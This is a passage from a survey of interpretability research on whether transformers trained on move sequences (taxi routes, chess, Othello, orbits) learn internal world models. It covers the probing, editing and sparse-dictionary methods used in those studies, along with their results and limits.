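Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern specific to that intersection. They identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the closest pattern. This method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

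To test whether the model uses these patterns, they edited them. They chose two intersections that were each one turn from the same destination but needed different turns to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the activations and added the other's. If the model uses the pattern, its next turn should be the right one for the other intersection. The model made that turn in at least one trial for 99.3% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, and in more than half the trials for 94.0%. In a set of 200 trials, the edit worked in 93%, compared with 8% for the patterns of random intersections.

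To test whether the model's map also included streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test, probes correctly identified the next intersection from the activations during ordinary rides 89.2% of the time, even for starting intersections left out of the probes' training.

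The model represents the direction of the destination separately from which turns are legal. Beckmann and colleagues found a part of the activations that encodes this direction. After they removed it, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but among rides to destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share that arrived fell from 94% to 23%.

A model with such a map still takes impossible turns because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It has to store patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation among them lies in only 244 of those dimensions. This overlap is called superposition, and it means that activating one pattern partly activates others. If the signal for the true intersection becomes weak, interference can make a wrong intersection's pattern the strongest. The model then favours turns that are legal at the wrong intersection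 but may be impossible at the true one.

The training data make some of these errors harmless. For 91% of intersections, the pattern is closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. If the model confuses two of these, its next turn is usually still legal, and its record of recent positions can help it recover its correct position.

Vafa and colleagues' tests put the model in situations where the signal is weak. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, the origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test rides, but they accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an impossible turn.

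In Beckmann and colleagues' versions of the tests, 8.5% of the map rides and 25.6% of the detour rides included an illegal turn. They sorted the failures in the map rides by what had happened to the position signal:

| Type of failure | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed by clearing interference |
|---|---|---|
| a similar wrong intersection became strongest | 25% | 80% |
| the true intersection was strongest, but others still influenced the turn | 24% | 90% |
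| the signal broke down and an unrelated intersection became strongest | 29% | 63% |
| a signal to give up the ride accompanied the interference | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal turns were sampled by chance, even though the model had given illegal turns almost no probability.

Beckmann and colleagues also reinterpreted the compression test. For each of 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model's activations at the end of both routes. The disagreements arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the model's position at the end of both routes was still correct in 99.8% of cases.

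### What the taxi studies leave open

The two studies agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues showed that the models' outputs don't follow the street map reliably, and Beckmann and colleagues confirmed this. Their measurements also support the earlier verdict on the models trained on shortest routes:

| Training routes | Intersections read reliably | Position edit usually works | Next intersection read correctly | Map rides with no illegal turn |
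|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| shortest with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

The evidence for a faithful map is therefore strong only for models trained on random walks. It is less certain how poor the other models' maps are. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe that recovered the current intersection from the shortest-route model 91% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues' method of comparing activations with averages did far worse on that model, perhaps because a trained probe can use information that the averages don't contain.

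For the random-walk model, the disagreement is partly about what counts as having a world model. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by outputs, so a model that takes illegal turns hasn't recovered the map, whatever its activations contain. Beckmann and colleagues prefer to ask separately whether a model stores the map, keeps track of its position and chooses suitable turns. The answers affect how to fix the model, since one that loses track of its position may need different training from one that never learned the map.

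It's also unclear how much of the failure comes from losing track of the position. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's pattern after every move, the share of map rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The share of successful detour rides rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score only from 0.524 to 0.691. Either something else causes the remaining failures, or the repair was too weak.

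The test of streets has a weakness too. In a smaller random-walk model, the correct next intersection was among the model's top five predictions for only 39.7% of streets after an inserted pattern, although this model navigated better than the large one. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed standard for testing world models and that different tests can lead to different conclusions.

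Changing the training objective can also help. When Beckmann and colleagues trained the smaller network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, probes read the correct next intersection 94.8% of the time, up from 81.9%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that another addition to training improved compression on the taxi benchmark without making the model worse at distinguishing states.

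### Searching for an illegal move

A tester can also check whether a model ever breaks the rules, without checking whether it has a full map. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a model sound if the move it picks is legal after every legal history from which play can continue. Soundness doesn't require the model to permit every legal move, so the network that always plays b is sound for the counting game. Balogh and Jelasity chose this modest standard because, by Gold's theorem, an observer can't in general learn the complete rules from examples, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that an observer can learn to produce only legal strings.

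Because no finite number of legal moves can prove that a model is sound, Balogh and Jelasity searched for illegal moves, one of which is enough to prove that it isn't. They trained 24 chess models on six sets of games, using four training methods. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Even at 99.75%, a model that makes 75 moves in a game has about a 17% chance of playing at least one illegal move, if its errors are independent.

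The searching program plays White and the model plays Black. Before each turn, the program checks every legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The program plays only legal moves, so any illegal move is the model's error. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, but not the 1% threshold used in the compression test.

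None of the 24 models was sound. The program forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games against a model trained to predict the next move on ten million random games, compared with 67.3% for an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The method from the taxi detours, which picks the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, generally did about as well as random play. A model can therefore respond legally to unusual moves and still fail against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

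The most robust model seemed to be one trained on 16 million human games. When games began with ten moves from its training data, the program forced an illegal reply in just under 40% of them. When games began with 60 random legal moves, it did so in 86.4%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this model usually steers play back towards familiar games, which hides its errors. Many of the other models became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Passing that length should not cause errors in a model that tracks only the board and the few facts about the past that matter in chess.

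The chess errors may have a different cause from the taxi errors. The taxi model's illegal turns were often legal at another intersection, which had wrongly become active in the model. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from the chess models' activations, then tried to force errors by making the probes' readings as wrong as possible. In the models trained on the most data, only 2% to 19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read, so a mistaken board, at least as these probes read it, explains few of the errors.

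### Teaching the model something new

A model may perform well on its training task by using shortcuts that are useless for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for such shortcuts with an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune the model on a small new task and examine how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe reads the model's activations.

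In the counting game, the tester could assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each of the three remainders. The tester fine-tunes the network on a few histories with these labels, asks it to label other histories, and then starts again with new random labels. If the network generalises by remainder, it will always give a and aaaa the same label. The examples may not cover every state, so more than one answer can be reasonable. The probe therefore measures whether the answers depend on the state in the right way, rather than their accuracy.

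It uses two measures:

- Respecting state is the probability that two histories get the same answer, given that they lead to the same state.
- Distinguishing state is one minus the probability that two histories get the same answer, given that they lead to different states.

A model needs to treat histories that lead to the same state alike and to distinguish histories that lead to different states. One that gives every history the same answer does the first perfectly but never does the second. Vafa and colleagues report scores from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

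Several kinds of network were trained on 20 million Othello games. Each network's top choice of move was legal at least about 90% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an identical transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks. So learning to predict moves had not given the transformer a useful tendency to generalise by board position.

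The networks seemed to group boards by their legal next moves instead. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to output the whole board and found that even when it got the board wrong, the board it produced often had exactly the right set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model grouped intersections in a similar way but could also tell them apart. A model can therefore group by legal moves and still have an accurate map, although a poorer model may learn only the grouping.

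### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to physics. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer on ten million sequences of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. But good predictions don't require the law of gravity. Johannes Kepler, for example, described planetary orbits as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them by a force.

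Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Each planet's next position depends on the masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of these quantities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

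They then fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, this gave

F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂).

For another sample, the procedure produced F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The five samples produced five different formulas, none correct. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the transformer had learned a collection of shortcuts instead of one law.

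### Building in the right assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer lacked assumptions that suit physics. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate item, like a word. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, the best linear prediction from these representations explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. The representations kept broad regions in roughly the right order but badly distorted fine detail.

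They trained new transformers on simpler data, with a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, and changed three things:

1. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions were similar from the start.
2. They added small random errors to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors when predicting a long orbit.
3. They limited how many past positions the network could use.

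When a model could use the last 100 positions, linear probes explained about 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and orientation, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. When a model could use only the last two positions, the probes explained about 99.9% of the variation in the force and less of the variation in the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

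The limit of two positions is a strong hint, because in Newtonian mechanics two successive positions are enough to determine the next one if the time step is short, and a researcher who didn't know the law wouldn't know to choose two. Liu and colleagues also found that the Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately, so someone who chose between the models by their predictions would have picked the wrong one for finding the force. With probes, they could easily read the force from the activations, but they had to know to look for it. They acknowledge that the network doesn't produce an equation.

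### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

In the version of *From Kepler to Newton* published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Liu and colleagues write that without such assumptions "it is impossible to learn" the law. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found evidence that an ordinary transformer learns at least part of it. They repeated the orbit experiment, but kept the trained network's weights fixed and fitted a linear probe to its activations. They compared the probe with other methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

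| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| linear probe on the original positions | 0.45 |
| linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The probe recovered the force much better from the network's activations than from the original positions, so it wasn't computing the force entirely by itself. Fine-tuning the whole network left almost no correlation with the force, far less than the original positions gave. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance but left its information about mass intact. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This is a less obvious explanation for the nonsensical formulas that Vafa and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning on 10,000 solar systems.

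The unchanged network hadn't learned Newton's law exactly either. The probe's average error was 24.5%, and symbolic regression on its predictions gave a formula with the correct 1/r² term plus an extra term involving distance and mass. Liu and colleagues had argued that the network couldn't learn the law because its map of positions was poor, but they had examined only its representations of the input items. Internò and colleagues found the force most clearly in a later layer, where the network had already combined several positions.

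Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests what a model does when it learns a new task. Fine-tuning is a common way to teach it one, so these results don't show that the probe measured the wrong thing. If fine-tuning destroys information about distance, the adapted model can't use that information, even though the original network had it. A poor result after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the original network never learned the law.

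Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had learned to predict simulated supernova explosions only poorly. A linear probe on the unchanged activations recovered almost nothing about the gas's internal energy, with an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning a whole network reduced the error to 18%, because the network learned the new task during the test.

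## Finding a known game state inside a network

Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can work out the true board after any sequence of moves. An investigator can therefore check whether a network trained only on moves encodes the board in its activations.

Othello starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so the current position isn't obvious from the list of moves.

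Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for each square outside the centre. The training data did not describe the rules or the layout of the board. In new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. When they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised whole games.

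### Training a probe

Li and colleagues recorded the network's activations after each move and paired them with the true board. They trained probes on four fifths of these pairs and tested them on the rest. The probes classified each square as "empty", "black" or "white". A linear probe calculates one weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picks the one with the highest sum. Their nonlinear probe was a small network with one extra layer, so it could combine activations in more complicated ways.

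A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and calculate the board itself, even if the network had not. As a control, Li and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on a network with random weights, which passes on some information about the moves but has learned nothing about Othello. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
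|---|---|---|
| random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one. The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained networks, so most of their success depended on something the networks had learned.

A second control limits the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can learn. Li and colleagues found that larger probes were more accurate, so accuracy partly reflects the probe's capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which the investigator also trains the probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 98% on real labels and 95% on random ones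 has a selectivity of only three points, because it can learn almost any set of labels. In tests on parts of speech, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy.

### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probe reads, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then ran the rest of the network and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

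They had to repeat the edit at every later layer, because each layer brings in unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back.

Without an edit, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.23 errors when judged against the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Editing reduced this to 0.22. In a second test, on altered boards that no legal game can reach, editing reduced the average from 1.76 to 0.18. The second result is more informative because it is harder to explain if the network stored only a summary of the moves, which the probe translated into a board. No sequence of legal moves corresponds to an impossible board, yet the edited network predicted the moves for such boards with few errors.

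Edits based on the linear probes made the predictions worse than no edit. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes overturning this conclusion in about twenty hours of work. Some neurons were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when one player was to move, and to the opposite colours when the other was. Nanda realised that the network labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

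In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the same network with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes labelled "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded about 75%.

To see why the labels matter so much, suppose, as a simplification, that the network stores two signals for a square, one for who owns the disc and one for whose turn it is.

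| Player to move | Disc | Ownership signal | Turn signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 |
| black | white | −1 | +1 |
| white | black | −1 | −1 |
| white | white | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "black" calculates a × ownership + b × turn + c and outputs "black" if the result is positive. The results for the two rows with a black disc add up to 2c, and so do the results for the two rows with a white disc. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of a, b and c works. A nonlinear probe can succeed by multiplying ownership by turn, since the product is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. Nanda suspects that the earlier nonlinear probes did something like this. If so, they were computing part of the answer themselves, although the random-network control had correctly shown that the network contained most of it.

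The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at each layer, without step-by-step adjustment. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, while the older method reached 0.12 on the same test. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

The finding has held up in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe works even on an Othello network with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and presented the results as further evidence that such models learn the board.

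Both teams studied the same trained network, but they labelled the board differently and so reached opposite conclusions about whether the network represents it linearly. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. An investigator looking for distance would call the representation nonlinear, while one who knew Newton's law of gravitation might look for squared distance and call it linear.

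The form of the probe is a similar choice. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that learns one code for each square, one code for each label, and a way to combine them. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with just over half as many parameters. Edits made with it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The 192 directions may therefore be parts of a more organised representation, which training a separate probe for each square would not have revealed.

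### Information that is present but unused

Investigators have found information in other networks that those networks don't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that process the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. Replacing the activations in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe found the right answer in a language model's last layer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong.

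An investigator can also remove the information from the network and check whether it performs worse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that such tests have found no necessary connection between how well a probe reads information and how much that information matters to the task.

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its board representation, but not that it always needs to. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the network's leading predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions often became legal in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to rely on simpler clues. This fits the earlier finding that an Othello network fine-tuned to output the board often produced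 a wrong board that had the right legal moves. But editing the board representation in the second half of the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, and the board representation contributes even when a shortcut is available.

### Many local rules

The edits don't show how Othello-GPT computes the board state. It can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

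In 2024, researchers found neurons that follow simple rules about a few squares. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of them. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, this neuron pushes the network's labels for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule makes sense because a move to A4 often flips the discs next to it in that line, which then belong to the opponent of the player who moves next.

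The rule can also be wrong, since a move to A4 may flip discs in a different direction. In 13 of the 50 games examined, at least one of B4 and C4 didn't belong to the opponent after the move. In six of these games, one of the squares was empty and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, it fired incorrectly, and the network reached the right label only after other neurons outweighed it, usually two or three layers later. The note conjectures that many such rules together produce the network's representation of the whole board, but it traces only one, which accounts for 20% to 25% of the change in the label of one square in one game.

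In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 is "mine". In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

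To test whether the rules describe what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues chose two lines of discs for each square, either of which would make a move there legal. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one of the lines. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases when that line made the move legal, and in 9% of cases when the other line did. So the neurons contribute to the moves that their trees describe, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without them.

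These results count against the idea that Othello-GPT contains the rule as a rulebook states it, as one statement about trapping discs that covers every square and direction. The network instead has many detectors for particular squares and lines, and some correct the mistakes of others. It isn't a lookup table of games, since its detectors work together on positions that weren't in its training data. But an error in one detector could affect one corner of the board and leave the rest intact, which wouldn't happen with a single general rule.

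Neurons may also be the wrong units to examine, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a smaller network on six-by-six Othello and replaced the neurons of each layer with a sparse dictionary, a list of 8,192 possible features of which only 10 to 30 were active at a time in most layers. The network's accuracy hardly changed, so the features preserved what the neurons had been doing.

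Zhang then fitted decision trees to the features. In the first layer, the trees described 58.1% of the features almost perfectly, with rules such as "nobody has played on square 19 yet". In the last layer, they described only 1.8% that well. The decline was smaller with a looser threshold, from 85% in the first layer to 71% in the last, though many of the trees for the later layers were too complicated for a person to understand.

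Zhang wrote about 700 descriptions of the game for the trees to use. Between 13% and 20% of the features remained poorly described even with a method more powerful than a single tree, which suggests that the list lacked the right concepts and that the investigator's vocabulary again limited what could be found.

Zhang also edited individual features. In one position, where the last move had been to square 32, Zhang swapped the activations of the features for a move to 32 and a move to 18. The probability of a reply that would be legal only after a move to 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. This is direct evidence that the network uses these features, but all six of Zhang's experiments came from a single game.

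### The board and the rules

An accurate internal board isn't enough to show that Othello-GPT has learned the rules. The successful edits on impossible boards are good evidence that it has a general method for finding a board's legal moves. Some evidence also suggests that it represents how a move changes the board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction in the activations that marks the discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted it for one flipped disc, the network's predictions moved towards the legal moves for a board on which that disc hadn't flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

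In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once to separate the board from the rules. In one variant of Othello, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, so the same moves can lead to different boards. The networks still represented the board in much the same way in both games, and a probe trained on one game could edit the board representation in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. Finding this representation therefore shows how a network encodes a position, but not which game it is playing. Chawla and colleagues found the information about which game was being played separately, in the middle layers. By changing it, they could control which game's rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both.

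Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of Othello more directly. Their linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also three kinds of illegal move from each other: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn. They also measured the total probability that Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves, a stricter test than checking its top choice. This total rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58, in the part of the game where Nanda and colleagues had found the board harder to read. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing the activations that mark a violation would make the network choose an illegal move.

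## Reading rules from internal states when the game is unknown

Investigators used the rules of Othello to label the boards for their Othello-GPT probes. An observer who had never heard of the game couldn't do this. They would see a network whose inputs and outputs are sixty symbols, but wouldn't know that each symbol stands for a square or that the squares form a grid.

This observer could learn something from the outputs alone. Every recorded game begins with one of the same four symbols, and after any of them the network gives substantial probability to just three others. With patience, the observer could find three ways of swapping the symbols that turn every legal game into another legal game, which are the symmetries of the starting position. For a compact description of the game's states, though, the observer might do better to look at the activations.

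### Grouping histories

An observer can record a model's activations after many histories, group similar ones, and note which group each symbol leads to from each group. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used such groups to search for counterexamples, but if each group corresponds to a state, the groups and the transitions between them form a state machine.

Rules can be read from the internal states of some small recurrent networks even when the game is unknown. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple method that treats the activations after each sequence as a state, follows where each symbol leads, and merges states that can no longer be told apart. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) groups the activations with a standard clustering method, then tries to split any group from which the same symbol leads to two different places. L* checks its table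 for the same kind of inconsistency, and neither method needs labels to detect it.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tried this on small transformers trained on sequences from a process with four hidden states and six symbols. X sorted the activations into four groups, counted how often each group followed each other group, and compared the results with the true probabilities. The table gives the average error, measured as KL divergence, where zero means a perfect match.

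| How well the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Groups shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The good result in the first row is weak evidence of learning, because an untrained network did almost as well. Training made a clear difference only in the second row. In the third, the groups were no better than random ones, although the networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. A good predictor of that process rarely assigns near-certain probability to one hidden state, so its activations may not form four distinct groups. X also gave the method the number of groups to find and used known labels to match them to the true states.

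Othello is also difficult because most boards from the middle of a long random game appear in no other recorded game, so the observer would have few repeated states to group. They have to look instead for parts of a state that recur, such as a disc on a particular square.

### Finding parts with a sparse dictionary

Sparse dictionary learning searches for such parts. It approximates each list of activations x as a sum,

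x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b and the d's are fixed lists of numbers. Each d is a feature, and each f is the amount of that feature present, which can't be negative. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that calculates the amounts and rebuilds the activations from them. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and also penalises large amounts, which leaves most of the amounts at zero.

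Suppose a network adds one pattern to its activations for each disc on the board. The activations for a whole board are the sum of these patterns, but across thousands of boards, the shortest description uses one feature per pattern. If two discs always appeared together, a single feature could cover both, and nothing in the data would lead the method to separate them.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on a chess network and as many on Othello-GPT. Some of the chess features responded to a knight on f3, or to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports features in Othello-GPT for the latest move, the owner of a disc, empty squares and legal moves.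 These studies show that board features can emerge without labelled training data. However, in another 2024 study, Robert Huben and colleagues reported that their autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT.

People who knew the games recognised what these features meant. Karvonen and colleagues scored each dictionary against a list of board properties, and acknowledge that such scores depend on the researchers' preconceptions. They also found many features that reflected only superficial facts, such as which symbols were present. An observer who doesn't know the game has no such list, but could still check how accurately a dictionary rebuilds the activations and how few features it uses. However, a dictionary can do well on both measures without its features matching the parts of the game.

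### Changing a feature without knowing its name

An observer can learn what a feature does without any labels, by switching it off or strengthening it and watching how the probabilities of the sixty symbols change. A feature for a disc on D4 would make some symbols more likely and others less, depending on which other features were active. From enough of these effects, the observer might work out that the symbols lie in lines, and eventually that the lines form a grid, though that last step is conjecture. The published edits to Othello-GPT show that its features affect its moves, but the researchers who made the edits already knew the board.

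Interventions can also test a grouping, even if the observer doesn't know what any of the groups mean. X replaced the activations after one history with those after another and measured how much the output changed. When the symbols revealed the hidden state well, a replacement from a different group changed the output by 0.227 more, on average, than one from the same group. The difference fell to 0.072 when the symbols revealed the state moderately well and to 0.002 when they revealed it poorly.

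Some signs of a broken rule can also be detected without labels. Cao and colleagues measured how far Othello-GPT's activations move from one turn to the next, compared with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. After an illegal move, the steps tended to become unusually short. A detector based on this pattern rated an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one about 68% of the time. The best of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder raised this to 75%, but choosing it required knowing which moves were illegal. The detector doesn't identify which rule was broken, and the network's output probabilities would probably be a better guide to legality.

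### Predicting the shape of the activations

For a process with hidden states, theory predicts more than a set of separate features. As in the dealer's game with two coins, an ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state. With three hidden states, every such belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. When symbol x appears, Bayes' rule moves the belief η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

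where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of producing x while moving from each state to each other state, and the bottom line is the total chance of seeing x. The process therefore determines which points in the triangle an ideal observer can reach, and these points form a shape.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer's activations take this shape. (The residual stream is the list of numbers a transformer holds for each position.) They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of a process with three hidden states, where the beliefs about those states form an intricate fractal. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the 64-dimensional activation space where the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories and repeated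 the regression, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

The network also kept information that it didn't need for its next prediction. In another of their processes, the third bit shows whether the two random bits before it differ. The first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but a network that discards it can't predict the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). In this case the shape was spread over several layers and appeared only when the researchers combined them.

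A regression can find beliefs that the network didn't learn to represent. In X's experiments, regression recovered the beliefs about as well from an untrained transformer as from a trained one, and at least as well from just the last four symbols. The fractal is stronger evidence of learning, because the fit improved as the network trained.

Later studies found that the shape also depends on the network. A transformer's attention handles all earlier positions in parallel, so it can't simply apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention heads carry out a constrained version of the calculation. They added the constraint to the theory and could then predict the attention patterns and the resulting shapes in detail.

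In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes and combined their outputs into one of 432 symbols. Nothing in the data showed that each symbol had five parts. A network that tracked every combination of hidden states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked the five processes separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations.

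The same arithmetic suggests how a transformer could hold an Othello board. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states. Giving every arrangement of the board its own corner would take about 3 × 10³⁰ dimensions, whereas tracking each square separately takes 128, which fits within Othello-GPT's 512. Separate tracking is consistent with what probes have found, but an observer without labels would still have to find the parts. Shai and colleagues found the parts in their model by varying one process while holding the other four fixed, which they could do only because they had built the data. They say that finding the parts without labels will need new tools.

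### From shape back to process

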